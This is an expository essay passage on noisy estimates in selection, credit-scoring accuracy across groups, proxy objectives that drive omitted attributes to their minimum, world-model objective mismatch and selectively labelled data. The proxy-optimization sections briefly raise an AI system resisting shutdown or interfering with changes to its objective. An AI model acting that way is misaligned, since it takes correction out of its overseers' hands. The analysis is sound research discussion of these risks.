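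Competition for a limited number of places can reverse which group is underrepresented. In the 2022 model, candidates choose how much effort to make, and a Bayesian chooser admits those with the highest posterior means. If the reward is small, the noisier group is underrepresented when few are chosen, as in the university example. If the reward is large and effort costs everybody the same, candidates from the noisier group work harder on average, and the other group is underrepresented. If the reward is large and effort costs one group more, for instance because its members cannot afford preparatory courses, that group is underrepresented however noisy its estimates are. Selecting both groups at equal rates tends to bring their average efforts closer together, and sometimes raises the quality of those chosen above what an unconstrained Bayesian would get. The Bayesian's advantage is therefore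 certain only if the selection rule does not affect the candidates' quality.

### When noisier selection looks better

The performance of a group's chosen members can be a misleading guide to how well a decision rule serves the group. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, by Lu and Smits (2026), explains why by comparing different amounts of noise in estimates taken at face value. If the selection rate is fixed, more noise never raises the mean true quality of the people chosen. If the cutoff is fixed and the number chosen can vary, more noise can raise it.

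Suppose a licensing board passes everyone whose estimated competence exceeds a fixed standard, and true competence is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With perfect information, 90% would pass, and their mean competence would be 0.195. If the estimates have an error with a standard deviation of 1, only 82% pass, but their mean competence is 0.229. The average is higher because the errors cause many barely adequate people to fail, and their competence was below the average of those who would otherwise have passed.

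Noise still makes the board's decisions worse. Lu and Smits measure the harm by counting each person wrongly passed or failed, weighted by how far their true value is from the cutoff. This loss can only grow as noise increases. For independent normal errors, they prove that noise can raise the mean only if more than about 80% of people would pass without it. If the errors tend to be positive for people with high true values, noise can do so whenever more than half would pass without it.

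Two groups with the same distribution of true quality can therefore have different success rates among those chosen, and the group with the higher rate may be the one the chooser judges less accurately. A regulator who sees only these rates couldn't tell whether noise, a stricter cutoff or a real difference in quality caused the gap.

### Mortgages in the United States

Lending is a good place to look for these effects because lenders rely heavily on one kind of estimate, the credit score, and record who repays. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used anonymized credit records of 50 million American consumers from 2009 to 2017, linked to property records, lenders and marketing data. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and defined low-income applicants as the bottom quarter by estimated income.

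To measure how accurate the scores were, Blattner and Nelson needed to know which rejected applicants would have defaulted. A rejected applicant has no mortgage to default on, so they checked whether the person fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying. More than 90% of applicants had some other loan, and among people who did get mortgages, those who fell behind on other debts were more likely to default on the mortgage. The method assumes that this link is similar for rejected applicants. Blattner and Nelson also inferred who was rejected. They counted someone as rejected if a mortgage lender checked the person's credit and no new mortgage followed within nine months, so some of these people may have changed their minds.

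They measured accuracy mainly by the AUC, which is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. A score no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The AUC of the score they studied, VantageScore 3.0, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for the rest.

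An AUC also depends on how much risk varies within a group, so a low one does not necessarily mean noisy scores. To separate noise from variation in risk, Blattner and Nelson modelled a Bayesian lender that combines the credit score with other information and knows how noisy the score is for each group. They needed to know how risky borderline borrowers are, so they used the fact that banks lend more freely just before regulators examine their lending to poorer areas. Defaults on the extra loans reveal the risk of people who would otherwise have narrowly missed out. The more their risk exceeds the average borrower's, the better lenders must be at telling applicants apart.

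In the model, the noise in the score has an estimated standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Yet Blattner and Nelson found almost the same default rate at the margin, 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. They read this as a sign that lenders were not holding minority applicants to a stricter standard out of prejudice. The similar rates are consistent with a lender that ranks applicants by posterior means. In the university example, borderline applicants from A and B also have the same expected quality, 0.85, but the admission rates differ sixfold. Equal risk at the margin is therefore not evidence that noise is harmless.

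They then used the model to estimate what would happen if the score were as precise for disadvantaged applicants as for everyone else, with the applicants otherwise unchanged. The approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points from about 35%, which closed about half the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the increase came from approving people whom a fully informed lender would have approved. For low-income applicants, the approval rate rose by only 0.8 points, because more precise scores helped some of them but also identified bad risks that lenders had been accepting by mistake. According to the paper's summary, equal precision could reduce disparities by approximately half, but the gap in approval rates shrank that much only for minority applicants. The low-income estimate is also less reliable, because the bank examinations had a weaker effect on lending to that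 group.

These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that risk and noise are normally distributed and that lenders make no excess profit. I find the direction more convincing than the exact size, because comparing scores directly with later defaults also shows lower accuracy for both groups.

### Whether the data or the algorithm is at fault

Blattner and Nelson argue that companies could do little to close the gap in accuracy between groups by building their scores with better statistics. They trained their own models on about 365,000 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 variables from credit reports, and these models were roughly as accurate as the commercial score. Training a separate model for each group didn't noticeably narrow the gap, and neither did reweighting the data so that both groups counted equally. This suggests that the same facts about a borrower's history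 predict default in much the same way in every group.

The groups differed in how much credit history they had. The score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. The score was also less accurate for people with past defaults or little variety in their loans, and both were more common in the disadvantaged groups. Differences like these accounted for 46% to 53% of the accuracy gap.

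The remainder was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Adding payday-loan records did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suspect that part of it is irreducible, because minority and low-income workers have less stable earnings and a first default may be harder to predict. They concede that other data, such as bank-account transactions, might help.

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about algorithms. They combined a neural network with gradient-boosted trees and trained the result on credit reports from a national panel of a million households, using only information that scoring companies may legally use. They trained each model on one quarter's records and used it to predict defaults from data eight quarters later. The table gives the AUC of a widely used credit score and of their model.

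| Group | Credit score | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by income | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Everyone else | 0.867 | 0.908 |
| Minority | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Non-minority | 0.864 | 0.910 |

Accuracy improved for every group, and most for the disadvantaged groups. The accuracy gap between income groups shrank from 0.132 to 0.053, and the minority gap from 0.062 to 0.029. The new model also performed much better on short credit histories. Albanesi and Vamossy say that this contradicts Blattner and Nelson, because a better algorithm made up for much of the weakness in the data.

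The two studies disagree less than that suggests. Both find that the same variables matter to about the same degree in every group, and that disadvantaged people have less informative files. Blattner and Nelson showed that fitting a separate model to each group does not help, but a better model for everyone might. Albanesi and Vamossy's results are good evidence that the commercial score failed to use some of the information in thin files. But more than a third of the income gap and nearly half of the minority gap remained.

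The populations also differ, since Blattner and Nelson trained on mortgage applicants and Albanesi and Vamossy on consumers in general. In the consumer data, about 18% of people were in default, and 85% of those in default in one quarter were still in default in the next. A model may gain a lot of accuracy by recognizing people who are already in default, but that would help less in telling mortgage applicants apart. Nobody has settled how much of the improvement this explains.

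Scoring a group more accurately does not necessarily rank it higher. In the full sample, the new model moved minority consumers up by about one percentile on average, but the measure of minority status was crude. It counted everyone in a postal area where more than half the residents were Black or Hispanic. Albanesi and Vamossy repeated the analysis on records matched to mortgage data that include the borrower's race. Low-income and young borrowers still gained relative to others, but minority borrowers lost about one percentile, even those who did not go on to default. A lender that adopted the model might therefore judge minority borrowers more accurately without approving more of them for mortgages.

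### Efficient and just responses

An efficient rule gets the most expected value from the available information. In the university example, that means selecting applicants by posterior mean, and there is a serious moral case for doing so. Places are limited, and giving one to an applicant with a lower posterior mean is expected to leave somebody else worse off. With vaccine shipments, the harm would be preventable illness. The rule is also impartial in one sense, because a posterior mean of 0.85 implies the same expected quality in either group. Overestimates can also harm the people they favor. For example, someone who gets a mortgage because of an overestimate may lose the house.

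The first objection to admitting applicants by posterior means is that equally good applicants have different chances of admission. An applicant with a true quality of 2, better than about 98% of applicants, has a 97% chance if they come from A and a 13% chance if they come from B. They have done nothing to deserve the difference. It arises from what the university knows about their school, and the university knows so little partly because of its own past choices.

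This is why a score can seem fair by one test and unfair by another. A posterior mean is calibrated, meaning that people with the same score are equally good on average, whichever group they belong to. Yet an applicant with a true quality of 2 has an average score of 1.6 in A and 0.4 in B. DeLuca, English and colleagues (2025) used linked US administrative data to test credit scores against two definitions of algorithmic bias and got opposing results. By calibration, the scores were biased against traditionally advantaged groups.

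A rule that is efficient today can also be wasteful later. Rejected applicants, like the unfunded remote district, produce no new records, so the noise persists. Blattner and Nelson warn of the same cycle in lending, where poor access to credit leaves people with thin credit files, which limit their access. If a discounted group also has less reason to invest in itself, as in Lundberg and Startz's model, the efficient rule can help create a real difference in quality.

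Admitting both groups at equal rates would address some of these complaints, but it would lower mean quality by 0.10. It would bring more people from B into the university, which would produce better records about B's schools. But equally good applicants would still have unequal chances. An applicant with a true quality of 2 would get in 87% of the time from A and 33% of the time from B. Taking estimates at face value brings these chances closer together, at 40% for A and 48% for B, but it also admits 14% of the applicants from B whose true quality is average and almost none of the average applicants from A.

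US law also restricts the choice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars credit-scoring models from using membership of a protected group, so a lender may not shrink scores by race. It could still shrink each score according to how thin the applicant's file is. Many would find this fairer because it treats people according to the evidence about them individually, but if thin files are concentrated in one group, the effect on that group could be much the same.

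More precise estimates for B would help on both counts. If the university could reduce B's error to 0.5, mean quality would rise to 1.57, above what any of the four rules achieves with the existing estimates. It would admit 10% of each group, and an applicant with a true quality of 2 would have an 87% chance of admission from either group. The university would have to spend money on this, perhaps to interview applicants from B or set them an extra test. If it cared only about the quality of its intake, it would spend no more than the rise from 1.28 to 1.57 was worth to it, but it would have reason to spend more if it also thought it owed B's applicants a fair assessment.

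## What happens to things the objective or the model leaves out

The university had a noisy estimate for every applicant from group B, but when an objective omits something altogether, the optimizer has no estimate to shrink and no margin of error to penalize. Suppose the health agency's program also decides how nurses in the remote district spend their hours, and its objective counts only the illnesses on the clinics' report form, which has no box for snakebite. Moving an hour from snakebite to malaria then raises the score, and the extra snakebite deaths don't lower it, so the program treats the hours spent on snakebite as available for other work.

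An omitted need that competes for resources with a counted one tends to lose, whereas a noisy estimate of a need may be too high or too low. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a general version of this point in an online discussion, which Neth quotes in the forthcoming philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*. Russell observed that if a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be very bad.

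### A model of an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this idea into a theorem. In their model, a designer cares about L attributes of the world, whose levels are s = (s₁, …, s_L). True utility U(s) rises with every attribute. Limited resources impose the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ.

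The designer gives a machine a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of them. The machine then changes the world gradually, always within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as it can go. The model includes no uncertainty, so noise causes none of the harm.

Their Theorem 1 says that if this process settles at some state s*, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. The proof is short:

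1. Suppose that some omitted attribute k is still above its lower bound at s*.
2. Lower k slightly. The proxy stays the same because it does not depend on k, but C falls, which frees some resources.
3. Use those resources to raise an attribute j that the proxy includes. C is continuous, so a small enough increase stays within the limit.
4. The proxy is now higher than it was at s*. But the machine was supposed to have maximized it, so the supposition in step 1 must be false.

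Neth points out that because the argument does not involve true utility, it also applies to a proxy that has merely been correlated with what people want. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The count may track good research at first, but eventually the department floods journals with variations of the same paper.

Step 2 is the most questionable step, because lowering an omitted attribute does not always free resources. If a website earns money only while its users enjoy it, making them miserable would reduce its revenue. An omitted attribute is safe to the extent that the counted attributes depend on it. A dairy farm run only for milk still feeds its cows, but it gives them only as much space as milk production requires.

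### Four attributes of a recommendation system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that chooses which posts to show its users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximize revenue plus engagement quality.

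A lower bound of zero on each attribute would change nothing. The constraint squares the attributes, so pushing one below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

Suppose all four attributes start at 5. Their squares add up to 100 and utility is 20, the highest possible. To maximize the proxy, the system splits the whole budget equally between revenue and engagement quality, raising each to about 7.07 (2 × 7.07² ≈ 100). Diversity and well-being fall to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

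Now suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and the other two at 5, for a utility of 12. This is closer to the starting point that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine, a chronological feed with high diversity and well-being. The same optimization ends in the same state, but utility has now risen from 12 to 14.1. If the system used up the spare resources first, utility would climb to 20, when all four attributes reached 5, and then fall to 14.1. Utility also rises, levels off and falls in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plot, and they report eventual losses for every pair of attributes the proxy could include.

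### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 1 says where the omitted attributes end up but not how bad that is. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss can be as large as you like. It says that these two statements are equivalent:

- For every utility level u, the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact.
- For every utility level u, every continuous proxy that rises with each of its attributes but omits at least one, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that if bₖ is below B, optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or lower.

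Compact here means closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that either needs more resources than are available or is worse than u. The set's definition doesn't include the lower bounds.

Compactness leads to large losses because it guarantees that one of the feasible states with utility of at least u has the highest proxy score among them. If the lower bound on k is low enough, the swap from Theorem 1 still works from that state, so the machine can lower k and raise j to get a higher score. The maximum of the proxy is therefore higher than the score of any feasible state with utility of at least u. Once the machine's score is close enough to that maximum, utility must be below u.

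In an example of Neth's, the only attributes are happiness x and beauty y, utility is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. If beauty cannot go below zero, happiness and utility both reach 4.25. If beauty could fall to −100, happiness would reach 4.32 and utility would be about −96. The machine would give up 100 units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness because its objective counts only happiness.

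Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, given some further conditions, the set is compact if returns diminish, meaning that the utility gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Economists often assume this, so the theorem covers many plausible cases.

### Neth's two balance conditions

Neth accepts both theorems but argues that compactness is the wrong test of whether optimizing a proxy does harm. In one way, it is too weak. Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 2, for a utility of 4, and neither can go below zero. Compactness holds, but maximizing happiness raises utility to 4.25. The theorem guarantees harm only if the lower bound is low enough, and zero is not low enough in this example.

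Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a floor. For any u below the floor, every state that meets the resource constraint qualifies. Those states include arbitrarily low attribute values, so the set is not compact. But a floor need not change what the machine does or whether people would regret it. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped function that keeps utility between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, but the best state is still about 3.32 of each attribute and the machine still ends up in a corner.

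Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every feasible state that puts it at its minimum is worse than the present.

Given Theorem 1, Minimal Balance implies that maximizing the proxy does not lead to the best state, and Actual Balance implies that it leads to a state worse than the present one. The table applies both conditions to the website and lists the attributes in the order revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being.

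| Starting levels | Utility at start | Utility at end | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 14.1 | Holds | Holds |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 14.1 | Holds | Fails |
| 1, 1, 5, 5 | 12 | 14.1 | Holds | Fails |

With either well-being or diversity at zero, the other three attributes can add up to at most 17.3. Actual Balance therefore holds only if utility starts above 17.3. A site where all four attributes start at 4 has a utility of 16 and fails this condition, but optimization still harms it because the system drives both omitted attributes to zero. It would be enough to require that every state with all the omitted attributes at their minimum is worse than the present.

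Minimal Balance is easy to believe but establishes little, because almost any proxy falls short of perfection, and the site that started at 1, 1, 5, 5 was still right to use one. Actual Balance does establish harm, but it comes close to assuming it, because someone has to judge that no amount of revenue could make up for losing the community's well-being, or that no number of prevented malaria cases could make up for abandoning snakebite victims. That judgment is easier to defend for the safety of a hospital's patients than for the diversity of posts on a website.

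Neth's general defence is that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and that people should not radically change what they cannot fully measure. This is most persuasive where things are going fairly well, because a district that has almost nothing has less to lose from a crude objective. Both conditions concern only where the process ends. Neth concedes that they can't be used to predict how soon the harm will come without further assumptions about the optimizer's path.

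### Changing the proxy

If any fixed proxy eventually does harm, the designers could keep replacing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell base their version on the sensitivity of each attribute, which is the utility gained from slightly more of it divided by the resources that this takes:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

For the website this is 1/(2sᵢ), so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. At each stage, the designers tell the machine to trade the least sensitive attribute against the most sensitive one and hold the rest constant. Under the compactness condition and some assumptions about the shapes of U and C, the process converges on the best possible state.

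On the damaged site, revenue and engagement quality are at 7.07, and diversity and well-being are at 0. The designers could repair it by changing which two attributes the system maximizes. They would first have it maximize revenue plus diversity. Engagement quality takes up half the budget and well-being none, so the remaining half would go to revenue and diversity, at 5 each. Having the system then maximize engagement quality plus well-being would bring all four to 5 and restore utility to 20.

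Neth objects that the designers would need to be able to measure every attribute and know how much each contributes to true utility. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. The machine must also leave all other attributes unchanged, including any that nobody can measure. Researchers have tried to approximate this with penalties for side effects. Using several proxies at once may also help, but if nobody can measure well-being, none of the proxies will include it.

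Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a weaker result that lets the machine affect the omitted attributes, as long as it never wastes resources. If the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes, utility is then certain to rise at first, and the designers have to replace the proxy before a rise is no longer guaranteed. The machine must not change the world faster than people can respond or interfere with their attempts to change its objective. If it can waste resources, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue.

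### Stopping when things get worse

Neth also discusses a less demanding remedy, in which people optimize the best proxy they have, stop when things start getting worse and then look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether utility is rising or falling. For the site that started at 1, 1, 5, 5, they could stop near the peak of 20 if the system used the spare resources first. For the site that started at 5, 5, 5, 5, utility would fall from the first step, but they could limit the loss.

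Neth doubts that people can reliably detect the turning point. Utility may depend on things nobody can measure, and the harm may arrive long after the decision that caused it. If life gets worse, the optimizer may not be to blame, since a natural disaster or a hostile competitor could have the same effect. An AI system might also resist being switched off. In the remote district, the agency would get no warning from its own records because the form doesn't include snakebite deaths, so someone would have to go there and check.

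In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can predict the point at which a proxy fails, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on how hard they optimize. Developers could instead stop at the first sign of trouble, which requires no prediction. The argument for a limit is stronger where harm is delayed or irreversible, because stopping may then come too late. But if nobody can predict where a proxy fails, it is also hard to know where to set the limit.

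### When the model leaves something out

If an objective includes something that the optimizer's model omits, the optimizer cannot foresee how its actions will affect that thing. Agents that plan ahead often rely on a world model, which predicts how the world changes in response to actions. *Towards Safe World Models*, a 2026 survey, points out that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action appear acceptable.

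*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) analyzes this mathematically. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks policy A above policy B when B would do better. It proves that if an agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, such as every small variation on some policy, almost any imperfect model is exploitable. The exceptions are models that rank all the policies in their true order, and trivial cases where the policies all have the same value. The proof shows that a misranked pair exists, but not that the optimizer will find it or that the mistake would be serious.

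A world model need not capture everything. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a good one as capturing the properties relevant to its purpose. In practice, the training method largely determines which properties the model captures. Engineers usually train the model to predict the next observation as accurately as possible, and then use it to choose actions. In experiments reported in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues found that better predictions did not always go with better control, a problem they called objective mismatch.

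Suppose a robot has to catch a ball that covers four of the 4,096 pixels in its 64-by-64 camera image. Training minimizes the squared error summed over all pixels, which all vary by about the same amount. Predicting the ball perfectly would remove about 0.1% of the total error, while predicting the background 1% better would remove ten times as much. As Murphy explains, a model with limited capacity may therefore use most of it on the background and neglect small moving objects. Similarly, when a model predicts illness across a country, a community with 0.1% of the patients contributes very little to the average error.

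### Measured cases

Several teams measured this effect in 2026 using DreamerV3, an agent that trains its world model partly by reconstructing the images it sees. In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) tested it on six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. They ran each task once with a plain background and once with frames from real videos behind the figure, switching to a random frame at every step. They compared DreamerV3 with their own version, which filters each image before it reaches the world model. The filter learns what to keep partly by predicting the action the agent has just taken. The table gives average scores.

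| Task | DreamerV3, plain | DreamerV3, distracting | TaskSense, plain | TaskSense, distracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 977 | 966 | 977 | 972 |
| Walker Run | 724 | 286 | 474 | 531 |
| Cheetah Run | 885 | 267 | 755 | 402 |
| Mean of all six | 777 | 397 | 708 | 490 |

The distracting backgrounds cut DreamerV3's mean score by almost half, although they were irrelevant to the tasks. Filtering with TaskSense recovered some of the loss. Islam and Huber describe TaskSense as matching DreamerV3 on plain backgrounds, but it scored about a third lower on Walker Run. They acknowledge that the filter may focus on the wrong features when those that predict the agent's actions differ from those that matter for long-term reward.

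Scores alone don't show what information a model has lost. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *StarWM*, tested this directly by placing a coloured shape in front of random video. The agent's actions changed the shape, its size and its colour, while its position was random at every step. They then trained probes, small models that try to read each attribute from the world model's internal state. DreamerV3 had recorded the shape's position almost exactly, though position was useless for prediction. But when it predicted 15 steps ahead, the probes became much worse at identifying the shape. Zhang and colleagues' own model kept the shape, size and colour almost perfectly and discarded most of the information about position.

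In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that does not reconstruct images. It performed about as well as the leading methods on standard tasks, but substantially better when the researchers made the crucial objects tiny, in one task shrinking them to a third of their original size. This is as expected if reconstruction neglects small things.

Each team built or altered a test to suit the problem its method was meant to solve. The results are good evidence that the failure happens, but they don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

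### Models that learn only what the task needs

A natural response is to train the model on what the objective requires instead of on whole images. The danger is that it may then lose track of side effects entirely. Murphy describes a principle called value equivalence, which allows a model to treat two histories h and h′ as the same if

Q*(h, a) = Q*(h′, a) for every action a

Here Q* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a and then acts as well as possible. For example, a delivery robot might earn reward only for parcels and be able to take a short cut through a flower bed. Once it has crossed, its future reward is the same whether the flowers are intact or crushed, provided that crushed flowers don't slow it down. The model can merge these two cases without making any error that its training would penalize. If it does, and the owner later adds a penalty for crushing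 flowers, the robot can't use this model to avoid crushing them, because the model doesn't represent the difference.

This follows from the definition, but direct measurements of lost side effects seem to be lacking. The closest experiments examine what models learn when they are trained only to help with a task. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) trained an agent to swing up a pole and balance it on a moving cart, but let it see the real cart only some of the time. The rest of the time, the agent relied on the output of a world model trained only to increase the agent's reward. The agent still succeeded when it saw just a tenth of the real frames. Its model had learned the difficult part, swinging the pole up, but was inaccurate about balancing, where an occasional look at the real cart was enough.

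*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examined a network trained to predict future reward in a video game. The network had mainly learned that the game contains a finite amount of reward, what each achievement requires, and what raises or lowers the player's health, all of which affect the score. But the researchers found this by altering the game state and watching the predicted reward change, so they could not detect knowledge that had no effect on that prediction.

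Engineers are likely to notice an omission that lowers the agent's score. When *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed individual objects from a game-playing agent's model, performance dropped significantly if the missing object was the one the agent controlled. Removing the flower bed from the delivery robot's model would not cause such a drop.

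The filters that help against distracting backgrounds could make this worse. By default, the model built by Zhang and colleagues keeps what the agent can control and what is predictable over time, and treats everything else as irrelevant. A child running near a robot might be neither controllable nor very predictable. Training the filter to predict reward as well made it better at following relevant objects the agent did not control, but this would help the child only if the reward depended on the child's safety.

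An agent with many goals can leave less out of its model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that anyone with a sufficiently general agent's policy can extract from it an approximate model of the agent's environment. The model becomes more accurate as the agent performs better or achieves more complex goals. If the delivery robot also had to tend the garden, it would need to tell crushed flowers from intact ones. But the result is about what an agent can predict, not what its objective rewards. If the robot were still rewarded only for parcels on its delivery rounds, it could predict exactly which flowers it would crush and take the short cut anyway.

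## When decisions determine what can be learned

The health agency could fix its report form by adding a box for snakebite. A lender's records already have a column for whether each applicant repaid, but the column is blank for everyone the lender refused. A better form wouldn't fill it, because those applicants never had a loan to repay or default on.

Selective labels are data that record an outcome only if an earlier decision allowed it to happen. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, define them formally. Let Y* be a person's true outcome and D the decision about that person, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The recorded label Y is then

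Y = Y* if D = 1, and Y is blank if D = 0

A lender who makes a loan sees whether the borrower repays it. A judge who releases a defendant before trial sees whether the defendant returns to court without committing another crime. An employer who hires someone sees how well that person does the job. Each wants to know P(Y* | X), the chance of a good outcome for anyone with recorded features X. A model trained on the complete rows instead learns P(Y* | X, D = 1), the chance among accepted people with those features.

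Filling in missing outcomes with a guess can be worse than leaving them out. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies hospital data in which untested patients are counted as healthy. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors test half of one group and a fifth of the other, at random and without error. The records will show the disease in 5% of the first group and 2% of the second. If the hospital then uses these figures to decide whom to test, it will test the second group even less.

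### What the earlier decision makers knew

Missing outcomes are harder to handle when past decisions depended on facts that aren't in the data. If decisions had depended only on recorded features, people who were accepted would resemble those who were refused with the same features, and could stand in for them. Statisticians call such outcomes missing at random. But a judge who sees the defendant can act on information that isn't in the file given to the model. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) treat reliance on unrecorded information as a separate source of error from selective labels. Their examples are a physician who has real-time test results that the model lacks, and a social worker who weighs what a caller said on the phone.

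Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases the 60 who have a relative in the courtroom, and 6 of them (10%) later miss their court date. Of the 40 he jails, 16 (40%) would have missed theirs if released. A model trained on the released defendants predicts 10% for anyone with this file, but the figure for all 100 would be 22%. Training the model on a million more files from the same judge would not change its prediction.

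Either problem can occur without the other. A bank that has always followed a fixed formula doesn't base its decisions on hidden information, but it has no outcomes for applicants below the cutoff. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap, meaning that some kinds of people had no chance of approval. A court with many judges may have outcomes for nearly every kind of file, but those outcomes may mislead because the judges knew more than the file contains.

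### Mistakes that last

Selective labels also affect which mistakes survive, because a lender sees repayment outcomes only for the loans it makes. A lender that judges a group too favourably soon finds out from the defaults, but one that judges a group too harshly makes no loans to that group and so never sees the repayments that would show its mistake.

Consider a lender that breaks even when 15% of borrowers default. It refuses any group whose observed default rate is above 15%. A group with a true rate of 10% deserves loans, but with only 20 past loans on record, four defaults are enough to shut it out. The probability of four or more is

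1 − (0.122 + 0.270 + 0.285 + 0.190) = 0.133

where the figures in brackets are the binomial probabilities of zero, one, two and three defaults. So the lender wrongly refuses such a group about 13% of the time. With 200 past loans it would take 31 defaults, which happens about 1% of the time.

Each year, the lender then makes 20 more loans to each group it still accepts and recalculates the group's default rate from all its loans so far. The table shows what happens over time to many groups with a true default rate of 10% and many with a true rate of 20%, which the lender should refuse.

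| Loans on record, if lending never stopped | Good groups refused | Good groups refused if the lender saw every outcome | Bad groups accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 41.1% |
| 40 | 17.4% | 10.0% | 22.8% |
| 60 | 19.2% | 7.3% | 14.1% |
| 80 | 20.1% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| 100 | 20.7% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

At first, the lender wrongly accepts more bad groups than it wrongly refuses good ones, but four years later the reverse is true. Most of the wrong acceptances get corrected, while wrong refusals accumulate because each year bad luck can lead the lender to refuse more good groups, and it gets no new repayment data from the groups it has refused. The third column shows the results if the lender were told how the applicants it refused would have behaved. The noise is the same, but most of the early mistakes get corrected.

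An internal audit would probably not catch this, because every group the lender refuses had a bad record when it was refused, and the good groups it still accepts are doing roughly as well as it expects. The cycle of thin credit files that Blattner and Nelson warned of has the same cause.

Shrinkage would help somewhat. If the lender knows that a typical group defaults at 10% and gives that prior the weight of 20 loans, then 4 defaults in 20 become 6 in 40, which is exactly 15%, and the lender continues lending. A fifth default would still make it stop lending to the group permanently.

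Favourable errors do not always correct themselves either. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) mentions predictive policing, where police discover crimes only in the areas they patrol. If they overestimate crime in an area, they send more patrols there, and those patrols find more crime. The police have to adjust the count of discovered crimes for where they looked before it can correct their estimate. A lender can test its estimate by making loans, because making more loans does not by itself raise the default rate.

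People who make these decisions also have a motive to leave mistaken refusals uncorrected. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* points out that in bail, lending and similar settings, a mistake becomes visible only if the decision maker was lenient and something bad happened. A judge may read in the newspaper about a defendant who was released and committed a crime, but never about one who was jailed and would have been harmless if released.

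### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Selective labels make it hard to tell whether a new decision rule would beat the old one. The core difficulty, as D'Amour (2025) describes it in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the evaluation data come from the decision system that the new tool is supposed to improve. An algorithm might recommend releasing a defendant whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows what that defendant would have done if released.

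Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, found a partial way around this by using the fact that some judges release many more people than others. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges, so that the two caseloads are alike. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 140 commit misconduct, meaning that they miss court or are arrested again. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 100 do. Their method, called contraction, then goes as follows:

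1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released. All of their outcomes are known.
2. Have the algorithm rank them by predicted risk.
3. Remove the riskiest 200, as if the algorithm had jailed them. That leaves 700, the same number that the strict judge released.
4. Count the misconduct among those who remain.

If 80 of the 200 had committed misconduct, then 60 of the remaining 700 did, compared with 100 of those the strict judge released. The algorithm would have jailed the same number of people with less misconduct among those released. The method doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, and it works even though the judges saw things the algorithm could not. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

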